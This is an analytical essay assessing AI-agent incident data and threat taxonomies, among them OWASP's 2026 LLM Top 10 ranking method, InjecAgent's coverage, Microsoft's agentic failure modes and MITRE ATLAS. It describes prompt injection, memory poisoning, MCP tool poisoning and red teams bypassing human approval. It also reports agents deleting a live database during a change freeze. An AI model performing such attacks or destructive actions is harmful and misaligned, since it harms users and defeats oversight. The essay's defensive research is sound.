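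However, the figure of 92 overstates the problem for software agents. The registry has 44 records of physical systems without generative AI, such as vehicles and robots, and its subtotals imply that all 44 are failures without an attacker. That leaves at most 48 such failures involving generative AI. The agent itself acted in 38 of these, and 34 of the 38 caused actual harm. In total, 81 records involve both an action by a generative AI agent and actual harm, so failures without an attacker account for 42% of those 81.

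These failures involve no malicious instructions, so a filter that blocks such instructions cannot prevent them. Other safeguards, such as requiring a person's approval before a coding agent deletes a live database, can guard against both the agent's own mistakes and an attacker's email. Help Net Security reports that OWASP makes a similar argument about Replit in its follow-up and concludes that safety and security teams should not work separately on such agents.

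Tests that contain only attacks would not reveal whether an agent is prone to such mistakes. To illustrate this, Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a benchmark that measures how well agents resist indirect prompt injection. It pairs each of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use with each of 62 attacks, which gives 1,054 cases. In each case, the tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction, and the test is whether the agent follows it.

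The registry classifies incidents by 12 "surfaces", meaning the kinds of system involved. Kumar and colleagues matched InjecAgent's tools to three of these:

| Surface | Tools | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise assistant | 7 | 434 | 41.2% |
| Browser agent | 7 | 434 | 41.2% |
| Coding agent | 3 | 186 | 17.6% |
| The other nine surfaces | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The surfaces without any cases include multi-agent systems, memory stores and MCP servers. But the result of 3 out of 12 depends on how the team matched tools to surfaces. InjecAgent runs its cases in a generic test program, so a literal reading would put them all under a single surface, "agent framework". The low number is a reason not to treat InjecAgent as a general safety test, but it isn't a fault in the benchmark, which was not designed to represent every kind of agent.

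The finding that InjecAgent contains no failures without an attacker is firmer, because it does not depend on any matching. Every InjecAgent case includes an attack by design. Kumar and colleagues compared only this benchmark in detail, but they point out that two other well-known benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentHarm, have the same limitation. AgentDojo's security cases also involve an adversary, and AgentHarm tests whether agents refuse harmful requests.

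They suggest covering the gap by varying the workload, the system's state, the agent's permissions and its means of recovery, without adding any malicious text. In a test modelled on the Replit case, the tester could ask an agent to investigate a fault during a change freeze, give it permission to write to the database, and make the harmless repair fail. The tester would then check whether the agent stops and asks, or tries something destructive.

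### How many incidents are missing?

If unrecorded incidents are of different kinds from recorded ones, a list could cover every incident in the registry and still omit common threats. For example, forged messages between agents may rarely appear in public records, either because they are rare or because victims seldom notice them.

The size of an incident database depends heavily on its rules for inclusion. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, another index that maps entries to OWASP's ten categories, has more than 7,000 entries, compared with Kumar and colleagues' 487. But it covers generative AI as well as agents, so the smaller registry didn't necessarily miss 6,500 agent incidents.

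The overlap between two databases offers another way to estimate what is missing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of failures between people and agents, looked at incidents with "agent" in the title in the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. It found 16 in the first and 20 in the second. Only six were in both, so the two databases together held 30 different incidents of this kind.

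Biologists use such overlaps to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method is called capture-recapture. Here, 6 of AIAAIC's 20 incidents, or 30%, were also in the AI Incident Database. If that database holds 30% of all such incidents, its 16 imply a total of about 53:

estimated total = 20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53

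By this estimate, about 23 incidents are in neither database. The figure is very uncertain because it rests on six matches. With four matches the estimated total would be 80 incidents, and with eight it would be 40.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the databases find incidents independently. Both link to media reports, so a famous case like Replit is likely to appear in both, and an obscure one in neither. Suppose 200 incidents occurred, 20 of them famous, and each database recorded half of the famous ones and 5% of the rest. Each would hold about 19 incidents, with five or six in common, much like the real figures. The formula would then give a total of about 66, a third of the true number.

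Other kinds of dependence make the estimate too high. If one database concentrates on countries or subjects that the other neglects, they will share few incidents even when each is thorough in its own area. Missed matches also raise the estimate, as might happen when the two databases describe the same event under different titles and only one title contains the word "agent".

Wang and colleagues' larger search shows how unstable the method is. They found 979 candidate records in the same two databases and removed 29 duplicates. The same formula then gives a total of between 7,100 and 7,500, depending on which database's copies they deleted. By this estimate, the databases hold about 13% of the relevant incidents, compared with 57% (30 of an estimated 53) for incidents with "agent" in the title. The two estimates can't both be reliable guides to how complete these databases are. The larger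 total may be too high because the team may have missed some duplicates and because part of the search used product names taken only from AIAAIC, which could have reduced the overlap.

Kumar and colleagues explain that their sources overlap and that they did not sample them at random, so the registry's 115 duplicates also can't be used to estimate how many events never became public.

After deriving 12 failure modes from 695 incidents, Wang and colleagues also checked whether incidents they had overlooked would require new ones. They sampled 280 records that their search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search had found about three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the two databases. All 23 fitted an existing failure mode. This is better evidence of completeness than the registry's 100%, because the failure modes were not derived from those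 23 incidents. But the sample is small, so as many as 12% of the overlooked incidents could still need a new failure mode, and the check did not cover incidents missing from both databases.

Finding those would require reports that don't depend on publicity. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that existing reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive details such as an agent's reasoning and browser history. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and CrowdStrike, proposed a system in August 2026 that would require members to disclose certain agent mishaps and preserve detailed records of them. If these reports included failures that never reached the press, researchers could check whether OWASP's categories fit those failures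 as well as they fit the famous cases.

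## OWASP's LLM Top 10: expert ranking against incident counts

A list can cover every incident and still put its threats in the wrong order. OWASP's older list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, ranks risks to software built on large language models (LLMs), and organisations use the ranking to decide which risks to guard against or test first. Earlier editions relied on expert judgement alone. For the edition published on 4 August 2026, OWASP also used counts of recorded incidents, and the ranking by incident count agreed only weakly with the experts' ranking.

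### How a vote and a database became one list

Lambros and Wilson (2026) explain the method in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Both helped lead work on the list, so they were checking their own project. Wilson is also an executive at a security company, as Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*. Lambros and Wilson describe their paper as exploratory and not an official OWASP document, and they have published their labels and code.

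About 29 practitioners scored the importance of 20 candidate risks. Ten came from the 2025 list, six were new, and four were narrower risks that the working group folded into broader entries. Three candidates concern agents most directly:

- excessive agency, in which an AI system has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs;
- persistent memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the memory an agent keeps between sessions;
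- MCP tool interface exploitation, which targets the standard connection between agents and their tools.

Lambros and Wilson converted the expert ranks and the incident rates to standard deviations above or below the average, then weighted the expert ranks 0.75 and the incident rates 0.25. For example, a risk 2 standard deviations above average in the expert ranking and 1 below average in incidents would score 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. They repeated the calculation 16,000 times with different plausible values to see how much each risk's position varied.

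According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one noisy year of data would not override practitioners' judgement. This concern is reasonable, but it does not explain why the weight should be 0.25 rather than 0.1 or 0.5. Lambros and Wilson compare two ways of combining the rankings but don't report results for other weights.

| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | Position in the analysis | Incident data used |
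|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Top pair | Yes |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Top pair | Yes |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Middle group | Yes |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Middle group | Yes |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Middle group | No |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Top of the bottom group | No |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Bottom group | Yes |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Bottom group | Yes |
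| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Bottom group | No |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Bottom group | Yes |

The published ranking is more precise than the analysis behind it. The plausible positions of the three middle entries overlap, so excessive agency could as easily be fourth or fifth. The analysis does not separate the last four entries, so improper output handling's exact place among them may mean nothing, even though commentators have explained why it came last.

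The vote alone determined the rank of three of the ten entries, because the team could not estimate how many incidents its classifier had missed for them. One of the three, unbounded consumption, in which an attacker runs up computing costs, rose four places. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which publishes the list, credits hundreds of expert contributors, but about 29 people cast the vote that carries most of the weight in the ranking.

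The working group, rather than the formula, decided which risks could appear on the published list. It left out all six new candidates, including memory poisoning, which the experts ranked fourth, and MCP exploitation, which they ranked seventh. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that this list now covers models as components of software, while the agentic Top 10 covers models that act. It also reports that the prompt injection entry now includes attacks that persist in memory. Dividing the lists this way may be sensible, but someone who reads only the LLM list would not learn how highly the experts rated these two threats to agents.

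### Sorting 6,639 records

Of the 7,714 records in the incident data, 6,639 had enough detail to label. Of these, 342 came from AIAAIC, which collects news of harm involving AI. The other 6,297 "incidents" (about 95%) are records from three vulnerability databases (CVE, GitHub's advisories and OSV), which describe flaws whether or not anyone exploited them.

Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each classified every record as one of the 20 candidates or "out of scope". A human reviewer decided the correct label for 1,200 records to measure the models' mistakes. Lambros and Wilson combined these labels with 323 further checks to estimate precision.

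Precision was 93% for prompt injection and supply chain risks, but only 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the databases that many AI systems use to find relevant text. The models often confused that category with data poisoning. Precision was 31% for hidden context exposure, in which a model reveals instructions meant to stay private. Attackers often expose those instructions to write a better prompt injection, so many records fit both categories.

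Another low figure, 33% for attacks that use fine-tuning to undo a model's safety training, comes from checking a single label, which was wrong. The calculation starts by treating every precision from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%, and the one wrong label lowers that to 33%. The 90% interval runs from 3% to 78%, so the check provides almost no evidence about the category.

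### Correcting a count for the classifier's mistakes

A raw count of labels can be too high because some labels are wrong, or too low because the classifier missed some cases. If precision and recall are known, one can correct for both:

true count = labelled count × precision / recall

Suppose a classifier assigns a label to 100 records with a precision of 0.13 and a recall of 0.5. Then 13 of the labels are right. Those 13 are half of the true cases, so the true count is 13 / 0.5 = 26.

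Lambros and Wilson write that categories with low precision get "large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise. This is backwards, since wrong labels are a reason to lower a count and only missed cases raise it. In the example, the corrected count would exceed 100 only if recall were below 0.13. In their next section, they correctly describe the correction for wrong labels as downward, so the mistake may be only in the explanation, not in the model.

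The assumptions about recall are a more serious concern. For 16 of the 20 candidates, nobody directly measured recall among the AIAAIC records, so the model uses an assumed value of roughly 1%. Nobody measured precision for these records either, so the model starts from an average of 50%. With those values, ten labelled news stories would imply 10 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 500 incidents, or 250 if recall were 2%. Lambros and Wilson call the 1% assumption conservative, but it can produce a large estimated total from a few stories. The model allows for uncertainty about these values, which is one reason many of its ranks have wide intervals.

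Precision also depends on how common a threat is in the records, as with the errors that CWEAgent flagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, that avoids this problem. The paper (2026) replaces precision with specificity, the share of records outside a category that the classifier correctly leaves out:

true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

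If the 100 labels come from 6,639 records, the classifier wrongly labels 87 of the 6,613 records outside the category, so its specificity is 98.7%. The formula again gives 26 true cases. If another set of the same size contained 260 true cases, a classifier with the same recall and specificity would find 130 of them and wrongly label about 84 other records. Its precision would be 61%, although the classifier is no better.

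The 13% precision can therefore be safely used for correction only if the checked records resemble the full set. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* recommends drawing the checked sample by the same method as the records used for counting, because a sample chosen for convenience can give misleading error rates. The 1,200 records had a different mix of categories from the full set, and Lambros and Wilson reweighted them in one of their later tests. Even with a suitable sample, the correction is unreliable if the classifier is so poor that its recall and specificity add up to about 1. The formula then divides by a number near zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable.

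### A kappa that compares rankings

After correcting the counts, Lambros and Wilson compared the incident ranking with the expert ranking for 17 risks. They left out the other three because the data were too weak to rank them properly. Agreement between the two rankings, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57.

This kappa compares two rankings of risks, whereas the kappas for ATT&CK and MAST compare the labels that people gave to the same sentences or traces. So a value of 0.20 here does not mean that two analysts would usually label an incident differently. The interval includes both chance-level and moderate agreement, so we can't tell from these data how closely the rankings match.

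Even perfect incident data might not match the vote, because the practitioners scored importance and the database measures frequency. A company may see many harmless leaks of hidden instructions and only one case of an agent emptying a bank account, yet reasonably give the emptied account priority. OWASP could test the experts' judgement of frequency by asking them to predict which categories will have the most records next year, and could ask separately how much harm each threat would do.

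In RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), Lambros suggests spending first on risks that rank high in both the expert ranking and the incident counts, then adjusting for a company's own exposure. Sensitive information disclosure is the clearest candidate. In OWASP's announcement, the co-founder of the security company Zenity says the two rankings agree most clearly on excessive agency, but Lambros and Wilson don't list it among the points of agreement. The rankings may also be less independent than Lambros implies, because practitioners read about many of the incidents that end up in public databases.

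The largest disagreements involve these five risks:

| Risk | Expert rank (90% interval) | Incident rank (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Weaponized LLM abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

### Why prompt injection is first in one ranking and twelfth in the other

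OWASP notes that prompt injection would have missed the top ten if incidents alone had decided the ranking. That comparison is among all 20 candidate risks, and the data are compatible with prompt injection ranking anywhere from 4th to 18th.

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to good defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the official list: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Neither that quotation nor Lambros and Wilson's similar explanation includes figures on attacks that defences stopped. But Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

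These statements are compatible if companies fail to stop models from being fooled but limit what a fooled model can do. If so, products without such limits should have more serious incidents, which researchers could check.

Lambros offers a different explanation in his RockCyber article. A CVE record describes a flaw in particular versions of a product, but prompt injection exploits the way models normally handle text, so there is often nothing to patch. This probably explains part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because some prompt injections do get CVE records, including the one that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

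The rule of one label per record may matter more. Help Net Security reports that prompt injection connects most of the incidents in OWASP's June 2026 review of agentic security. A model that must choose one category could file such an incident under its consequence, such as a data leak. The counting rule could then change the ranking, as with the CWE Top 25. The 93% precision for prompt injection does not rule this out, because cases filed under other categories don't affect precision. To check, two people could relabel a random sample, allowing several labels per record, and count the additional prompt injections.

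The experts may also overrate prompt injection. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that last year's list may influence voters, and prompt injection has now come first three years in a row, so some of the experts' confidence may come from seeing it at the top of earlier lists.

### Is misinformation underrated?

Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. Invicti quotes OWASP's warning that a confident wrong answer can lead to a wrong action when it drives a decision or a tool call, and that this happens more often than voters assumed. This is a realistic danger for agents, which could, for example, invent a security flaw and send an engineer to investigate it at night.

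Lambros and Wilson attribute misinformation's high rank by incident count largely to deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation in the AIAAIC data. Deliberately making a fake video doesn't involve a model giving a wrong answer, so such cases are poor evidence that agents act on their own mistakes. The experts may have ranked misinformation low because they don't consider deepfakes a weakness in LLM software.

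The deepfake explanation is incomplete. Lambros and Wilson also apply it to weaponized LLM abuse, which has 863 records. AIAAIC supplied only 342 records in total, so at least 521 of the 863 came from vulnerability databases, where deepfake stories are unlikely to appear. Some of these records may be mislabeled.

Lambros and Wilson also found that the classifier behind the incident ranking put too many records into a few categories, including misinformation and sensitive information disclosure. They think the correction for precision and recall solves this problem, but that correction is weakest for the AIAAIC records, which matter most for misinformation. Sensitive information disclosure is the best example of agreement between the rankings, but that agreement may be partly luck because the category is overfilled.

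To test whether OWASP's warning is justified, someone could read a random sample of the misinformation records and count those in which a model's false output led to a bad decision or action. Until then, misinformation's second place is weak evidence that defenders underrate this risk.

### Memory poisoning and the problem of new threats

Lambros and Wilson conclude that memory poisoning and MCP exploitation are too new to have left many public records. This is plausible, because vulnerability databases take time to cover new products. Help Net Security describes the first malicious MCP server found in the wild, a package that worked normally for fifteen versions before its maker added a line of code that stole data.

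Memory poisoning could also be common but hard to notice. An attacker might plant a false payment instruction in March that the agent follows in May, when nobody connects the two events. The classifier could have labelled some cases as prompt injection or data poisoning instead. Or the experts may have ranked the threat too high because researchers have demonstrated it in memorable ways. The incident interval of 6 to 20 is too wide to support any one of these explanations over the others.

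These explanations make different predictions. If the threat is merely new, the number of records should rise as more agents use long-term memory. If victims fail to notice it, investigators who search the memories of deployed agents should find planted text that nobody reported. If cases are recorded under other headings, relabelling the records should reveal them. If none of this happens, the experts probably overrated the threat.

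Such predictions matter because the current explanations can reconcile the expert vote with almost any incident count. A low count can mean that defences work or that a threat is new, and a high count can mean that the category is too broad. Each explanation may be right, but OWASP chose them after seeing the data. Before the next edition, it could state publicly which results would persuade it to lower a risk's expert rank.

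### What the records leave out

The three models classified 2,394 of the 6,639 records, or 36%, as out of scope. Lambros and Wilson describe these as harms from other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition errors and biased hiring tools. AIAAIC supplied only 342 records, so at least 2,052 of the out-of-scope records came from vulnerability databases. Many of these are probably ordinary software flaws that the team's keyword search found because their descriptions mentioned AI.

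Like the Agent Incident Registry, these sources omit failures that companies don't disclose, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. Excessive agency could therefore be more common than the records show.

Overlapping categories make the counts even less reliable. A deepfake video of a politician could be classified as misinformation, weaponized abuse or "cross-modal safety bypass", which covers attacks through images, video or sound. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that their model can't correct for this overlap, because human reviewers also struggled to resolve it.

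The counts also can't reveal a missing category, because the records were labelled with the taxonomy's own 20 candidates. A record of any other threat had to go into the nearest category or be marked out of scope. Descriptions of a sample of the 2,394 records by people who hadn't seen the categories, like those Pitre and colleagues collected for failed debates, could show whether any records suggest a new kind of LLM threat.

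In the only separate check on agents, Lambros and Wilson classified 46 agentic incidents that another OWASP team had collected. They reproduced only 26% of the label assignments, or about 12 if each incident had one label. A match rate this low is better evidence that the labelling works poorly for agents than that it works well, although they present it as modest corroboration.

### What "robust" means here

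The expert ranking comes from 29 people's votes, which do not depend on how a classifier labels incident records. Lambros and Wilson nevertheless call this ranking "robust" because four other classifiers and a check against human labels did not change it, but those tests concern the incident ranking.

For the first test, Lambros and Wilson set the rule for choosing a winner in advance, then had four models relabel the evaluation records. The existing classifier scored 0.863 on balanced accuracy (average recall across categories), and the best challenger scored 0.744. For the second, they ranked the categories once by the classifier's labels and once by the human reviewer's. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.918, where 1 means identical.

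These results suggest that changing the classifier would not greatly alter the order of the incident counts, so classifier error is a less likely explanation for the disagreement with the experts. The results are not evidence that the experts' ranking is right.

The tests are also less independent than they seem. According to the paper, three of the four challengers are models that originally labelled the records, and all four date from 2024 or 2025. The paper is also unclear about which classifier produced the ranking. It reports that the three models labelled 2,394 records out of scope, but also that the classifier behind the ranking never used that label. About 38% of the 1,200 human-reviewed records were out of scope, so that classifier can have labelled at most 62% of them correctly.

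A single reviewer, who was also an author of the project, settled all 1,200 human labels. The reviewer first labelled each record without seeing the models' votes and disagreed with their consensus about 900 times, but overruled it only 553 times after seeing the votes. The reviewer therefore switched to the models' answer in at least 347 cases. Some of those changes may have corrected real mistakes, but they also made the human labels a less independent test of the models.

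Lambros and Wilson published the reviewer's first labels as well as the final ones, so anyone can recalculate precision and the ranking with the first set. A second reviewer could label the same records without seeing any votes, which would give the first measure of how closely two people agree on these categories. To check whether the list also matches what happens outside public databases, OWASP would need confidential incident reports from companies.

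## Microsoft's failure modes and MITRE ATLAS: revising a list as evidence arrives

OWASP revised its LLM list using a vote and counts of public records. Microsoft revised its taxonomy of agent failures after a year of red teaming, in which its own staff attacked deployed agents. The first edition came out before most of that testing, so it can be treated as a forecast and checked for accuracy. MITRE ATLAS, the AI counterpart of ATT&CK, records the level of evidence behind each technique, which could make such checks easier.

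### What Microsoft expected in April 2025

Bryan, Severi and colleagues describe 27 failure modes in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. They call ten "novel", meaning that only agents have them. The other 17 are "existing" failures, which also occur in other AI systems but are more likely or more harmful in agents. The taxonomy also distinguishes security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society and can occur without an attacker.

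| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 6, such as a malicious agent posing as a trusted one | 4, such as an organisation forgetting how to do work it has delegated |
| Existing | 10, such as memory poisoning and bypassing human approval | 7, such as hallucinations and misread instructions |

The team interviewed outside developers, consulted groups across Microsoft and drew on its own experience of attacking AI systems. It is unclear how much each source contributed. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) put the red team's findings first and described the list as grounded in "concrete and realistic failures". A year later, Microsoft called the same edition "largely forward-looking".

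Every entry has an illustrative scenario, but only memory poisoning has an experiment. An email assistant stored a planted instruction and acted on it for 4 of 10 relevant test emails. When the team told the assistant to check its memory before replying, the rate rose above 80%. With only ten emails, the true rate behind the first result could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The experiment still shows that a reasonable instruction from a developer can make this failure more likely.

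Bryan and colleagues list the same six possible effects for all six novel security failures. The failures differ mainly in the attacker's route, such as taking over an existing agent or adding a new one. Classifying them by route helps an engineer decide where to restrict access, but an investigator who sees only the damage could not tell which failure occurred.

### Seven additions in June 2026

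Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* attributes the second edition to four developments:

- OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, spread rapidly after its launch in January 2026. An early audit found 512 vulnerabilities, and its marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins.
- MCP became the de facto standard, and 99 vulnerability records for MCP software appeared in 2025.
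- Agents that operate a computer through its screen moved from research into products.
- The red team had twelve months of results.

A new category can mean that the first edition missed a threat, that Microsoft has split an old category, or that new technology has created a threat. The last column below gives the most plausible reason for each, judging by the definitions in the two editions.

| Added category | What happens | Closest entry in the first edition | Likely reason |
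|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party component brings in instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Tool compromise | New technology |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to fit the task redirect the agent's goal | Agent compromise | Finer division |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or excessive permissions | Agent impersonation | Finer division |
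| Computer-use visual attack | Content on a screen carries instructions that people don't notice | Cross-domain prompt injection | New technology |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps | Memory poisoning | Missed threat |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools | Tool compromise | New technology |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | None | Missed threat |

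The first edition's clearest omission was the disclosure of hidden instructions. That edition was supposed to include older failures if agents made them worse, and Microsoft now argues that this one qualifies. A chatbot that reveals its instructions mostly causes embarrassment, but an attacker can use an agent's instructions to learn which tools to target. The red team found that many of its most damaging attacks depended on such details.

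The argument that new technology prompted the revision is weaker than it looks. MCP had been public since November 2024, five months before the first edition, although it was not yet a standard. Bryan and colleagues also mentioned limiting which parts of a user interface an agent can operate, so they already had screen-based agents in mind.

The first edition of Microsoft's taxonomy defined cross-domain prompt injection, its name for indirect prompt injection, as covering instructions in "any data source that the agent ingests". That would include a screenshot, yet Microsoft writes that visual attacks have "no meaningful precedent" in that edition. A separate category for visual attacks may still be valid if they call for a different safeguard. For example, a filter that examines only text could miss instructions in an image.

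Some of the additions overlap. A poisoned tool description from an MCP server fits both supply chain compromise and MCP abuse. Goal hijacking is close to "agent misalignment", which the first edition listed as an effect of other failures, so an analyst could record one incident as prompt injection, goal hijacking or both. Microsoft reports no test of whether people can apply the new categories consistently.

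### Which predictions held up?

According to Microsoft, the year of red teaming "confirmed some predictions, falsified others" and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. But the announcement doesn't identify any prediction that failed or category that Microsoft removed or merged. It also describes frequencies as "high" or "very high" without giving the number of tests.

The findings support three of the original 27 entries. Testers defeated human approval more consistently than any other safeguard, and in several cases they caused serious harm without any human action after the agent had started. Cross-domain prompt injection, which Bryan and colleagues had called potentially the most significant failure, was the most reliable way into a system, and testers often combined it with memory poisoning. The malicious OpenClaw plugins support a fourth entry, tool compromise.

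All four are existing failures. Microsoft reports no results for the six novel security failures, which were the boldest part of the forecast. Bryan and colleagues expected all six in multi-agent systems. If the red team mostly tested agents that work alone, those predictions have not been adequately tested. If it tested many multi-agent systems and rarely found these failures, the predictions may be among those that failed. The number of attempts for each category would show which is the case.

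The Replit incident of July 2025 is evidence of Microsoft's foresight, because three months earlier its paper had described agents wrongly deleting database records. The poisoned email that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot is weaker evidence, because Microsoft may have learned of the flaw from the researchers' private report before it published the list.

Most entries are hard to falsify because they are only claims that a failure can happen, which a year without a case doesn't refute. The claims that agents make 17 existing failures worse are easier to test. Researchers could build an agent and a chatbot on the same model, give both the same misleading material, and compare the harm.

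For a proper forecast, Microsoft could state the probability that each failure will cause a publicly documented incident within a year. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the average of:

(probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose Microsoft gave prompt injection a 90% chance and agent impersonation 20%, and only the first occurred. The squared errors would be 0.01 and 0.04, which average to a score of 0.025. Someone who answered 50% for both would score 0.25.

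This score covers only the threats on the list, so researchers would also need to count incidents that fit no category. Otherwise a list of only a few near-certain threats could score well.

### How ATLAS separates attacks from research

ATLAS and Microsoft's taxonomy are not fully independent. In 2020 Microsoft worked with MITRE and 11 other organisations on the list that became ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) also names Microsoft among 16 contributors to ATLAS's recent expansion. A threat may therefore appear in both lists because the same people suggested it.

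In autumn 2025, MITRE expanded ATLAS with agent attack techniques it had developed with the security company Zenity. Zenity counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques, adapted from its own list of attacks. Two of them resemble categories that Microsoft added the following June. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers manipulating an agent through its memory or earlier messages in a conversation, which is close to Microsoft's session context contamination. The other technique, discovering an agent's configuration, describes capability disclosure from the attacker's side. This is evidence that Microsoft's first edition missed both threats, since others had named them months before the revision.

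ATT&CK requires evidence from real attacks, but ATLAS also admits techniques known only from research. Since autumn 2025, MITRE has given each technique one of three evidence levels:

- **Feasible:** it has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

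Readers can therefore learn about a new threat early without mistaking it for a common one. Cunningham and Dotter report that users can now filter the list by level. A company with little time might start with the Realized techniques, while a developer designing next year's product might want techniques from all three levels.

A technique can be easy and likely even if its level is low. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) rates reading an organisation's technical blogs to plan an attack as only Feasible, although anyone can do it. Victims would rarely know that an attacker had read their blog, so reports of real cases are probably scarce.

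A high evidence level can also mislead, because MITRE marks which kinds of AI system a technique applies to but gives the technique only one level. For example, "Acquire public AI artifacts" is Realized and applies to predictive, generative and agentic AI, but a reader can't tell from the level whether any of the real attacks involved an agent.

PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS data, also lists poisoned agent tools as Realized. One of its case studies is a security researcher's demonstration with a poisoned add-on for the AI agent ClawdBot. MITRE classes this demonstration as an exercise. Another case may justify the Realized level, but readers would have to check the case studies to find out.

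The levels may also lag behind events. According to *MITRE ATLAS*, a reference page on another website, Microsoft confirmed in February 2026 that attackers had poisoned agents' memories in the wild. Yet PromptRiskDB lists the parent technique, agent context poisoning, as Demonstrated. MITRE may rate the memory sub-technique separately, or it may not have updated the parent. Readers could tell which if MITRE published a date and a source for each change of level.

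In 2026, MITRE moved ATLAS to monthly releases and began publishing rapid reports on major incidents. Sundar (2026) presented MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw in February, four months before Microsoft's revision. MITRE also added entries in response to real attacks. Zenity explains that SesameOp, a backdoor that received its commands through an OpenAI service, inspired a technique covering the misuse of AI services.

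The list has grown from 112 techniques and sub-techniques in autumn 2025 to 170 in August 2026, according to EC-Council, a security training company. EC-Council calls all 170 "techniques", but the figure probably includes sub-techniques, since LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for an intermediate version. The number of case studies rose from 33 to 57 over the same period, so the supporting evidence has grown at least as fast as the list, although some case studies are exercises.

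Microsoft has a category named for MCP, while MITRE ATLAS covers the threat in its entry on tool poisoning, which includes tools that an agent reaches through MCP. Akto, which sells security software for agents, considers the lack of a technique named after MCP a gap in ATLAS. Microsoft's category is easier for a developer to find, but MITRE's broader one will still work if another protocol replaces MCP, and it lets analysts compare counts from before and after the change.

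Researchers could also test whether ATLAS's evidence levels help predict attacks. They could take the techniques that MITRE rated Feasible or Demonstrated in September 2025 and count how many had become Realized a year later. If Demonstrated techniques moved up more often than Feasible ones, the levels would help defenders anticipate attacks. The researchers would need old copies of the list, because many entries in the July 2026 file have the same modification date, 27 May 2026, regardless of their earlier changes.

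### Red teams that plan their work from the list

Microsoft offered its first edition to security staff as a guide for probing AI systems and designing realistic test attacks. It now tells red teams to treat the seven additions as "mandatory coverage areas". This is sensible for finding known problems, but it makes later red-team results weaker evidence about the list.

Suppose a taxonomy covers half the flaws in a set of agents, and all the flaws are equally easy to find. If testers spend 90% of their time on the taxonomy's categories, about 90% of the flaws they find will fit it. The taxonomy will then appear to cover about 90% of the flaws instead of 50%.

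The same problem affects rankings. If testers try to bypass human approval in 40 projects and succeed in 30, but try agent impersonation in only four and succeed in three, they will report ten times as many bypasses as impersonations, even though the success rate is 75% for both. Microsoft's statement that testers exploited approval bypass most consistently would be much more informative if it included the number of attempts.

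Microsoft's red team found failures that the first edition of its taxonomy had missed, so the list did not entirely determine what the team found. To learn how many failures the taxonomy still misses, Microsoft could reserve part of each project for testers who have not seen it. Two other people could then sort the findings into the taxonomy's categories, with "none of these" as an option. A rising share of "none of these" would show that the taxonomy was becoming less complete.

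Outside testers could do some of this work. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft programme that works with universities, researchers and regional experts. Their results would be a good check on the taxonomy if Microsoft did not ask them to work through it, although many of them will already know it.

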